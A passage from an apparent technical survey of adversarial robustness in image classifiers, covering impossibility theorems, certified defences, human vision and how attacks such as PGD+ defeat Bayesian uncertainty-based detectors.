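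The reply depends on the attacker staying within the limit, though, and the critics' objection is stronger on that point. A real attacker can make changes with an $L_2$ length above 1.0, and many changes much longer than that still look harmless.

### Why larger balls would not be enough

Proven defences exist for a given image, a given norm and a small radius. Enlarging the radius year by year would not lead to a general defence, because some ordinary changes to an image are too large to cover this way. For example, if a 32 by 32 picture is black on one side and white on the other, moving the vertical edge between them three pixels to the right changes 288 colour values by the full range. That change has an $L_2$ length of 17, while the largest radius for CIFAR-10 in the table is 1.0.

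In a hazy photograph of a dog, every value might lie within 0.3 of mid-grey. A uniform grey square is then at most 16.6 away, so a certificate with a radius of 17 would have to guarantee the label "dog" for a picture that shows nothing. For such a photograph, no classifier could be right about every image in a ball that allowed changes as large as the moved edge. A general defence would need a proof about a differently shaped set, containing the images that still show the same thing, and no formula for that set is known.

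## Theorems on whether robust classification is possible

A certificate covers only one classifier and one image, but since 2018 several groups have tried to prove that every classifier of a certain kind of data must have adversarial examples. If such a theorem applied to natural images, the search for a general defence could stop. But each theorem assumes something about how the data are distributed, and either the assumption is false for natural images or nobody has shown that it is true.

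The theorems also use different definitions of an adversarial example. Some include any small change that alters the prediction, and others include only small changes after which the prediction is wrong. The difference matters near the true boundary between two classes, where a small change can alter an input's true class and a perfect classifier should change its prediction.

### A 1% error set on a sphere in 500 dimensions

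Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task. The data lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. In 500 dimensions, the argument for the inner sphere goes like this:

1. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so the average square is 1/500. Each coordinate therefore has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045, and its distribution is close to a normal curve with that standard deviation.
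2. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, and that its errors form a cap, meaning all the points above some height along the first coordinate. A normal distribution has 1% of its probability more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap starts at a height of $2.33/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.10.
3. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it lies only about 0.10 from the cap.
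4. Two random points on the sphere are almost at right angles as seen from the centre, because the products of their coordinates mostly cancel. The distance between them is therefore about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41.

So a typical point is about fourteen times closer to an error than to another random point, even though the classifier is 99% accurate. The cap is the best case for the defender. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the shape with the fewest neighbours for its size, implies that any other error set covering 1% of the sphere is on average at least as close. For a classifier with accuracy $p$ in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

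These are real errors, because the attacked point stays on the inner sphere. But the theorem does not limit a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. It compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15, so no change smaller than 0.15 can make it misclassify a point. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with a suitable design on 50 million points, and it learned a perfect boundary. When they trained the same design on only a million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points but still had adversarial examples.

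Natural images are not spread evenly over a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average $L_2$ distance of 6.59 from the data. The errors of an ordinary network with a similar error rate (0.7%) lay at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits allows much more robustness at a similar error rate. They add that even if a similar theorem held for real images, it would mean only that robustness requires fewer errors.

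### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a generator produces the images from a list of $d$ random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The generator has to be smooth, so that a small change to the random numbers makes only a small change to the image. If it stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$, and the classifier puts no more than half of the images in any one class, then the share of images whose label changes within a distance $\eta$ is at least

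$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

For $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. Whether a change of $2L$ is small depends on $d$. If images are scaled to have the same typical length as the list of random numbers, that length is about $\sqrt d$. With $L = 1$, a change of 2 is then 20% of an image's length for $d = 100$ and 2% for $d = 10{,}000$.

This theorem covers any small change to an image that changes the prediction, so it applies even to perfect classifiers. When a perfect classifier's prediction changes, the image's true class has changed too, so the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The theorem also applies to people. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if small changes can't fool people, the theorem's assumption that natural images come from a smooth generator with many random inputs must be false.

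The limits are also loose in practice. Using a generator with 100 random inputs as a stand-in for CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that for a quarter of the images, a change of at most 10% of the image's length is enough to alter any classifier's answer. For an adversarially trained network, the corresponding figure was 0.2%. Even if the assumption were true, the limit would allow a classifier up to 50 times more robust by this measure.

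They also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many of the image changes that fool them. This would help explain why attacks transfer between networks, again provided the images come from a smooth generator.

### Classes that fill the space of pixel values

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did without a generator. They treated an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, and described each class by how densely it fills the cube. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has $U = 1$. If the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube, a random image from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within $L_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

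$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

For a class with $U = 1$, at least 99.97% of its images are already misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. But images from such a class look like random noise. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image instead stays within half of its range, the class fills at most $2^{-3072}$ of the cube, so $U$ is at least $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$. The theorem then gives no guarantee until $\varepsilon$ exceeds 18, about ten times the $L_2$ length of a change of 8/255 to every value. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly related, so real classes probably fill a far smaller part of the cube than this.

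Shafahi and colleagues discuss this way out themselves. They also tested the common belief that images with more pixels are harder to defend. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56 by repeating each pixel. They proved that the $L_2$ change needed to defeat every classifier exactly doubles, as does the length of the image, so extra pixels alone make no difference. CIFAR-10 images have about as many values as the enlarged digits (3,072 and 3,136), but their classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and how changes are measured.

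### How concentrated are real images?

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, identified a property, concentration, that spheres, normal distributions and many other cases share. A data distribution is concentrated if every set that holds a noticeable share of the data lies close to almost all of the rest. If a classifier's errors make up such a set, an attacker can move nearly any input into it with a small change. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier's label for the changed input differs from that input's true class.

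Any data with independent coordinates are concentrated in this sense, so an attacker has to alter only around $\sqrt n$ of their $n$ coordinates. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that an attacker can find such changes in a practical amount of time, which grows as a power of $n$. But images with independent pixels are just static, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images are concentrated. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that they are. Proofs of this kind rely on most points in a high-dimensional blob being near its edge, and they fail if natural images are all near the middle.

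Researchers can test this on real images by searching for a hypothetical error set that contains a fixed share of the images and has as few others as possible within the perturbation limit. If few others lie that close, concentration doesn't rule out a robust classifier whose errors all fall inside the set. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) developed this method and found a large gap between the robustness that the geometry allowed and what the best networks achieved. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searched among sets with a flat boundary. For CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, this raised the estimate of achievable robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%, compared with 73.71% for the best network on RobustBench.

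This is strong evidence that concentration is not what limits today's networks on CIFAR-10, but it isn't evidence that 93% is achievable. The estimate requires only that a suitable error region exists, and Prescott and colleagues say that finding a classifier whose errors fall only in that region may be much harder. Real classifiers are also more likely to fail on confusing images than on images that happen to lie in such a region. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore considers only error sets made up of images that people find hard to label, a restriction that can only lower the estimate.

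### A task in which accuracy costs robustness

Other theorems start from what a classifier learns. In "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" (2019), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of $+\eta$ or $-\eta$, depending on the label.

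A single weak feature barely predicts the class, but the average of 3,072 of them with $\eta = 0.054$ has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by $2\eta$, or about 0.11, can shift the mean of each weak feature from $+\eta$ to $-\eta$. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is unaffected, but it is at most 95% accurate.

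Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier. If the strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, a classifier with accuracy $1-\delta$ on clean data has accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$ under this attack. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack.

The theorem could explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, but it depends on how one defines an adversarial example. After the attack, nearly all the evidence in the input points to the other class, so the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate rule possible for this task, changes its answer. Tsipras and colleagues count that as an error because they keep the original label. Mahloujifar and colleagues noted in 2019 that this definition agrees with one based on the changed input's true class only if small changes never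 alter the true class. In that case, a rule that always gives the true class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so there need not be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### Features that people ignore

Do photographs contain weak features like those in the artificial task? Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the trade-off theorem, argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that they do. By a non-robust feature they meant a pattern that really helps to predict the class, but that a small change to the image can reverse. Their main experiment had four steps:

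1. Take a training image from CIFAR-10, say a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat".
2. Make a small change to the image so that an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat". To a person it is a mislabelled dog.
4. Train a new network on nothing but such images, and test it on normal photographs with their correct labels.

The new network labelled 63% of the normal test images correctly, although nearly every training label would have looked wrong to a person. In a second version, the new label was always the next class in the list, so the features visible to people were consistently paired with the wrong class. The network still got 44% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

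On this account, a network has adversarial examples partly because it learned its task well, using patterns that people can't see. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks trained on the same kind of photographs will learn many of the same patterns. But it doesn't explain every case. In his reply, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and training on them taught a new network nothing useful about real images. The original experiment also showed only that ordinary training picks up non-robust features, not that a classifier needs them to be accurate.

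### How much data, how large a network, how much computing

A robust classifier might exist but be hard to find. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in "Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" (2018) that robustness can require far more training examples than accuracy does. In their main model, the points in each of two classes are normally distributed around that class's centre, and the two centres are mirror images of each other.

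Suppose each example has 10,000 values. In one class, the values average +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern that the learner doesn't know, and in the other class all the signs are reversed. Each value also has noise with a standard deviation of 6. A learner who has seen one labelled example can use it as a template, multiply it value by value with a new input, and add up the results to get a score. The pattern contributes about 10,000 to the score and the noise about 3,600, so the sign of the score is right more than 99% of the time. But the template is mostly noise, and its values are so large that an attacker can move the score by about 24,000 by changing every value of the input by just 0.5.

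Averaging 100 examples shrinks the noise in the template from 6 to 0.6, so the same attack moves the score by only about 5,100, which leaves nearly half of the signal. In general, Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single example can be enough for accuracy in $d$ dimensions, but robustness needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, whatever the learning method. Photographs don't form two such clouds. In a second model, closer to black and white digits, the gap disappeared if the classifier first rounded each pixel. Still, the theorem fits the results of adversarial training, where extra images brought some of the largest gains.

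Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke studied size in "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" (2021). Suppose a network with $p$ weights fits $n$ training examples so closely that it has also memorised part of the noise in their labels, and each example has $d$ values. They proved that its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ weights can be enough to memorise the labels, but memorising them smoothly takes about $nd$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The proof assumes that the labels contain noise, that the weights are not enormous, and that the data are distributed roughly as on a high-dimensional sphere or as a mixture of such distributions. If photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways, a smaller network could be enough. The law doesn't apply to networks that don't memorise noise. It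 also gives only a minimum size, so a network that meets it can still be fragile.

Computing time may be an obstacle even when data are plentiful. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn, who showed that if a robust classifier exists, a fairly small number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But Bubeck and his co-authors also constructed a task in which an accurate but fragile classifier is easy to learn, while any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs an exponential number of steps to find the robust one. Much of practical machine learning works from such averages. They designed the task to hide the robust rule, and nobody has shown whether a robust rule for classifying photographs is hidden in the same way.

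### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

A system that may refuse to answer appears to have an easier job. Florian Tramèr proved in "Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them" (2022) that the difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose a system labels clean images correctly without raising an alarm, and for every change up to $\varepsilon$ it either gives the right label or raises the alarm. Anyone could turn it into a classifier that never refuses and that withstands every change up to $\varepsilon/2$:

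1. Take the image received, which an attacker may have moved by up to $\varepsilon/2$ from the original.
2. Search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the system accepts without an alarm.
3. Return the label that the system gives to that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within range and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, since it is at most two steps of $\varepsilon/2$ away. The system accepted that image, so its label must be right. A perfect detector for changes of 8/255 would therefore yield a perfect classifier for changes of 4/255. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$.

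This argument holds for any distribution of images, including photographs. But step 2 could take longer than the age of the universe, so a fast detector might exist even if no fast robust classifier does.

The result is still useful for checking published claims. Tramèr took 13 detectors from the literature and calculated the robust accuracy of the classifier each one implied, ignoring the classifier's running time. In 11 cases, the classifier would have been far more robust than any then known. Either those 11 groups had unknowingly made a huge advance in robust classification, or they had overestimated their detectors. Overestimation is much more likely, given how the ten detectors of 2017 fared.

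### Recent work on instability in high dimensions

"The Good, the Bad and the Ugly" (2024), by Grzegorz Głuch and colleagues, proves that every learning task in a broad class has at least one of a defence, a watermark and a transferable attack. A watermark lets a model's owner expose a stolen copy with inputs that look ordinary but make the copy fail. In a transferable attack, an efficient attacker produces inputs that look like normal data and fool every efficient defender. A task with a transferable attack can serve as a building block for cryptography, so it has to be computationally hard. This setting is quite different from one where attacks are confined to a norm ball, because attacks only have to look like normal data and the defender may flag suspicious inputs. The theorem doesn't establish which of the three exists for photographs.

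In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin compare twelve rigorous results, including most of those on geometry. Two of the twelve, which Bastounis helped to prove, show how a network can be fragile even when a robust one exists for the same data. In the first, some networks with the same architecture and perfect accuracy are robust and others are fragile, and a fragile one can have almost the same weights as a robust one. In the second, the classes are well separated, but every accurate network of a given size is fragile, while a larger network is both accurate and robust. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin accept that there is a gap between the theorems and practical systems. But they think the theorems give a plausible explanation of why current classifiers are vulnerable, and that regulators who demand reliability have to take these results into account.

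Theory also explains why ordinary testing misses adversarial examples. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that the probability of a random change moving a point across a nearby flat boundary falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. On ImageNet, two standard networks had adversarial examples for 94% and 97% of the images. Random changes drawn from a ball with ten times the radius of the successful attack caused an error on only 2.5% and 1.4% of those images. The result leaves open whether a better classifier could avoid having adversarial examples.

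### Well-separated classes

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues gave the most direct reply to the claim that accuracy and robustness conflict. In "A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" (2020), they measured how close images from different classes are in standard datasets. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.21 apart in the $L_\infty$ norm, or about 54/255. Attacks limited to 8/255 can make two images identical only if they start within 16/255 of each other.

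They also proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when such a gap exists. If any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the closest member is always right, and no change smaller than $r$ can alter its answer. A gap of 54/255 would give robustness up to 27/255, more than three times the usual limit. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness seen in practice comes from training methods rather than the data.

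This theorem is hard to turn into a working classifier for two reasons. First, it requires knowing every possible member of each class, which is what a classifier is supposed to learn. With only the training images to compare against, choosing the label of the nearest one in pixel distance is right for fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 test images. Second, the gap between classes holds for photographs that somebody took, but not for all the images that people would recognise. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found show that there are pictures within 8/255 of a horse that people would not call a horse.

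In "Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable" (2023), Ambar Pal, Jeremias Sulam and René Vidal looked for the general condition behind such cases. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if most of each class is packed into a tiny part of the space, whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. (They call such data "concentrated", which is almost the opposite of what Mahloujifar and colleagues mean by the word.) They also proved that a robust classifier does exist if the classes are packed into small regions that lie far enough apart. For data close to a few flat, low-dimensional sheets, they built a classifier that is provably robust to larger changes in some directions than in others.

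Photographs probably satisfy the first part of this condition, since random pixel values practically never form a picture of a dog. For the same reason, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee that photographs have adversarial examples at small distances. The second part, that the regions are far enough apart, is plausible for small changes. It remains unproven because nobody has a description of the regions.

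### Human vision

People still see a dog after most changes that make a network classify the image as an ostrich. Since the brain is a physical system, some robust classifier of natural images appears to exist already. No correct theorem can rule it out, but human vision is less robust than people think.

In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures by up to 32/255 to fool a group of neural networks, then showed people the pictures for about a fifteenth of a second. When people had to choose between two classes, they picked the attack's target more often than they otherwise would. In a 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit, showed two altered versions of a picture side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no value had changed by more than 2/255.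 These effects were small, and the changes biased a forced choice without making people see a cat. Also in 2023, Guy Gaziv and colleagues reported much stronger effects on what people saw, using changes computed on adversarially trained networks. This agrees with the labelling test by Bartoldson and colleagues, whose attacks also targeted a robust network.

Human vision is only partial proof that robust classification is possible. Nobody can run a white-box attack on a brain, because that would need something like the gradient of a person's judgement with respect to each pixel. Every experiment so far has used image changes designed to fool networks and relied on them transferring to people, so people's robustness against the strongest attack is unknown and must be lower than these tests suggest. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the true class of a photograph is what people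 say it shows, so people as a group can hardly be wrong about it. However, people also cope with cropping, tilting, fog and stickers, which today's robustness certificates don't cover.

### What blocks a positive proof

So no theorem rules out a robust classifier of natural images. A proof that some classifier is robust to every harmless change would need a precise description of which images occur and which changes preserve each image's class.

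Sampling can largely replace the first description. If a classifier has certificates for 74% of a large random sample of photographs, we can reliably estimate the share for future photographs of the same kind. The second description has no such substitute, because a dataset contains labels for photographs but not for the altered versions around them. People can't supply the missing labels either, because there are up to $17^{3072}$ pictures, or about $10^{3780}$, within 8/255 of one small colour photograph.

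A norm ball avoids the difficulty only if it is small enough to contain no images from another class. In 2020 Tramèr and several colleagues altered handwritten digits so that people read a different digit, while staying inside the norm ball within which a classifier's label was certified not to change. The classifier therefore kept the old label, which was now wrong.

A more flexible approach is to let a generator define the permitted changes, for example as everything it can produce by varying the pose, lighting and background of a dog. A proof about that set is possible in principle, but it would cover only the images the generator produces as dogs, and the generator learned what dogs look like from a finite number of labelled pictures, just as a classifier does. If it leaves out an unusual breed or produces something that is really a wolf, the theorem is still true, but the set it covers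 doesn't match the images that people care about.

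## Using Bayesian uncertainty to detect adversarial images

A classifier that could detect when an image is unlike its training data could leave it unlabelled, and so might not need a description of every harmless change. Bayesian detectors depend on attacks pushing images off the data manifold, where networks drawn from the posterior should disagree.

A Gaussian process shows why one might expect this disagreement. It is a Bayesian model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions instead of weights. The smooth curves that pass through a handful of data points nearly coincide close to the points and spread out in the gaps between them. The spread at a given input is the model's uncertainty there.

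### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into one part for ambiguity in the picture and one for disagreement between the networks:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

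$H$ is entropy, and the averages run over the posterior. The mutual information between the label and the weights is the epistemic part. Suppose the posterior contains just two networks, A and B, with equal probability, and every picture shows a cat or a dog:

| Picture | A's probability of "cat" | B's probability of "cat" | Total (bits) | Data (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
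| Unfamiliar | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Blurred | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clear | 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the attacker's goal, a picture of a dog that both networks confidently label "cat". It gets exactly the same scores as a clear picture of a cat.

### Dropout uncertainty in 2017

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran each image through a network 50 times with Monte Carlo dropout and measured the variance of the 50 predictions:

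$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|p_t\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big\|^2.$$

Here $p_t$ is the list of class probabilities from run $t$, and $T = 50$. With one run per network, $U$ would be 0.405 for the unfamiliar picture in the table and zero for the other two.

They combined this score with the kernel density estimate that Carlini and Wagner also tested. The combined detector reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. (AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random attacked image than to a random unattacked one, so guessing gives 50%.)

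The same experiments showed the weakness of the uncertainty score. One of the attacks was an iterated form of FGSM, closely related to PGD. Uncertainty rose above that of the original for 83.4% of the CIFAR-10 images when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, but for only 4.0% when it ran well past that point. This is probably because the dropout versions of the network disagree about an image just across the decision boundary, while nearly all of them give the same wrong label to an image far beyond it. The combined detector still caught the longer attack, but only through the density score, which C&W attacks evaded on CIFAR-10 even though they weren't designed to.

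Carlini and Wagner found the uncertainty score alone harder to evade. It flagged 95% of C&W attacks on CIFAR-10 that were not designed to evade it. When they used their usual method of treating "attacked" as an eleventh class, the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The uncertainty score is computed from probabilities, while the rest of the attack uses logits. The two differ in scale, and no fixed weighting kept them in balance.

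So they stopped attacking the score directly. They drew several dropout versions of the network, froze the random choices in each, and minimised the average C&W loss across them. When every version confidently gives the attacker's label, the variance is also close to zero. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Evading this detector on CIFAR-10 took changes five times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network, with an average $L_2$ length of 1.1. This was a larger increase than for any of the other nine detectors. Evading a detector on the network's inner layers took changes only 34% larger. Carlini and Wagner explain that fooling every dropout version is about as hard as fooling a separately trained network. Disagreement between versions therefore gave some protection. But a length of 1.1 is still less than the 1.74 that results from changing every colour value by 8/255.

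### More hopeful results

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested four kinds of Bayesian neural network on MNIST, including one based on dropout. They computed the attack's gradient from the average prediction of 100 sampled networks, which is the right target for a Bayesian classifier. Accuracy fell quickly as the perturbation limit grew, but uncertainty rose, much as it did for random noise. They concluded that uncertainty could be used as the basis for detecting adversarial images.

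However, the attack was FGSM, which is not designed to lower uncertainty. The closest comparison with noise also used $\varepsilon = 0.5$, enough to turn any digit into a grey square. One of the four networks was highly confident about two kinds of random noise that showed no digit, which counts against the assumption that networks disagree on inputs unlike the training data.

Results with Gaussian processes were similarly encouraging. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) found that even untuned thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many settings.

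Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared several uncertainty measures on larger photographs of cats and dogs, using 20 dropout runs per image. Only mutual information gave a useful AUC. Most of the others did worse than guessing, which they attributed to the many ambiguous photographs in the collection. An ambiguous photograph has high entropy even if nobody has attacked it, so a detector based on entropy raises false alarms. This was the best evidence yet for the Bayesian argument, because mutual information isolates disagreement between the dropout runs.

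### Errors in the cats-and-dogs experiment

Feng and colleagues went through the published code and found three errors, each of which could make the detector look better than it was.

- *Batch normalisation in training mode.* These layers rescale a network's internal features. In training mode they use the average and spread of whatever batch of images is passing through, and in normal use they should use fixed values. The code processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, so an image's score could depend on the group it came from. A real detector would have no such clue.
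- *Ruined noisy images.* The experiment included images with harmless random noise, which a good detector should accept. Pixel values ran up to 255, but the code cut them off at 0 and 1. This destroyed most of the content and made the noisy images look nearly alike. The network had very low epistemic uncertainty about them, so the detector accepted them, and each one counted as a success.
- *Softmax applied twice.* A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax. The attack software expected logits and applied softmax again, which turns probabilities of 100% and 0% into 73% and 27%. This flattens the loss that the attack tries to raise, and a weak attack leaves images near the boundary, where uncertainty is high and detection is easy.

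The extra softmax should matter less with two classes than with ten. Both versions of the loss rise as the true class's average probability falls, so an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient moves in the same direction under either, unless rounding interferes. The other two errors probably contributed more to the original result. But Feng and colleagues found the double softmax in all the earlier code they examined, including code for ten-class data.

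With the errors corrected, the detector did no better than chance, even against an attack designed only to change the predicted label. Mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty. A stronger attack first fooled the network with dropout switched off, then lowered the network's uncertainty. This attack cut accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

### Scoring a classifier that may refuse

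Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests, scoring the classifier and detector together by selective accuracy. The system refuses the most uncertain images first, and selective accuracy is the share of correct labels among those that remain. If a test has 50 clean images that the classifier labels correctly and 50 attacked images that it gets wrong, selective accuracy is 50% with no refusals. After 50 refusals, it reaches 100% with a perfect detector, which refuses all the attacked images first, and 0% with the worst possible detector, which refuses all the clean ones first. Refusing at random keeps it at about 50% throughout.

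Average selective accuracy is the mean accuracy over refusal rates from 0% to 99%. Feng and colleagues give its range as 12.5% to 87.5%, which assumes that accuracy changes in a straight line as images are refused. The change is actually curved, and the exact limits are about 15.3% and 84.7%. For example, if 50 of 100 images are labelled correctly, a perfect detector that refuses 25 leaves 50 correct labels among 75 images, an accuracy of 67% rather than the 75% a straight line would give. The lowest scores are therefore even closer to the worst possible than the published range suggests.

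Their main attack, PGD+, works in two stages:

1. Run 40 steps of PGD against the label, computing the gradient from the average prediction of 10 networks drawn from the posterior.
2. From there, run another 40 steps that lower total uncertainty, while staying within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.

By the end of the first stage, the networks' top prediction is usually wrong, so lowering uncertainty tends to make them more confident in the wrong label. PGD+ worked better than 80 steps spent on either the label alone or a weighted sum of the two goals.

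The table gives average selective accuracy at the usual perturbation limits. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing. Function-space variational inference is a newer approximation that works with the functions a network computes instead of its weights.

| Data | Approximation to the posterior | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
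| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | Function-space variational inference | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space variational inference | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The FGSM scores are good, which fits what Rawat and colleagues had seen. A few exceed 84.7% because FGSM's single step leaves some attacked images correctly labelled. Under PGD, the score falls far below 50% in most rows, even though the attack doesn't take uncertainty into account. Scores that low mean that the system rejected clean images before attacked ones. Lowering the threshold can't fix this, since it would only remove more clean images.

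Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the closest of these methods to the exact posterior, did best. Even under PGD+, it scored 60.2% on MNIST, which is better than refusing images at random but far below the 84.7% a perfect detector would score. On FashionMNIST it scored below 50%. Both results come from a network of about 100,000 weights, and nobody knows whether a near-exact posterior over a large network would do better.

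These tests used total uncertainty, but their results also limit how well mutual information could detect the attacks. Mutual information is one of the two non-negative parts of total uncertainty, so if PGD+ pushes the total to 0.08 bits, mutual information is at most 0.08 bits. A detector based on mutual information could then work only if clean images had even less of it.

Uncertainty is also commonly used to detect images of a different kind from those a classifier is meant to handle, and this too fails under attack. Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 pictures with photographs of house numbers. Without an attack, the three methods they tested scored between 77% and 81%. After PGD had lowered the uncertainty of the house numbers, the scores fell to about 15.3%, the worst possible, because the system rejected nearly every CIFAR-10 picture before any house number.

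### Uncertainty is another function of the image

An uncertainty score is a number computed from the pixels, and an attacker who knows the model can compute its gradient. If the system refuses any image with $U(x) > \tau$, the attacker needs a change $\delta$ that satisfies three conditions:

$$\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \text{the label of } x+\delta \text{ is wrong},\qquad U(x+\delta)\le\tau.$$

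The detector is secure only if no allowed change to an image can fool the classifier while keeping its uncertainty low. The manifold argument supports a much weaker claim, that networks tend to disagree away from the training data. That may be true of most images in the norm ball, but the attacker is searching thousands of dimensions for exceptions. An attacker can aim for a case that Feinman and colleagues themselves described as hard to detect, in which the attacked image lies close to the data of the wrong class and far from the decision boundary. By Tramèr's reduction, a detector with no exceptions would also imply that a classifier exists that is robust to changes up to half as large.

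An operator might try refusing images with suspiciously low uncertainty as well. But attackers can also choose how uncertain the system should be. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed an attack on the whole posterior predictive. The attacker picks a target distribution $\pi_A$ over the labels and solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid x+\delta, D)\big),$$

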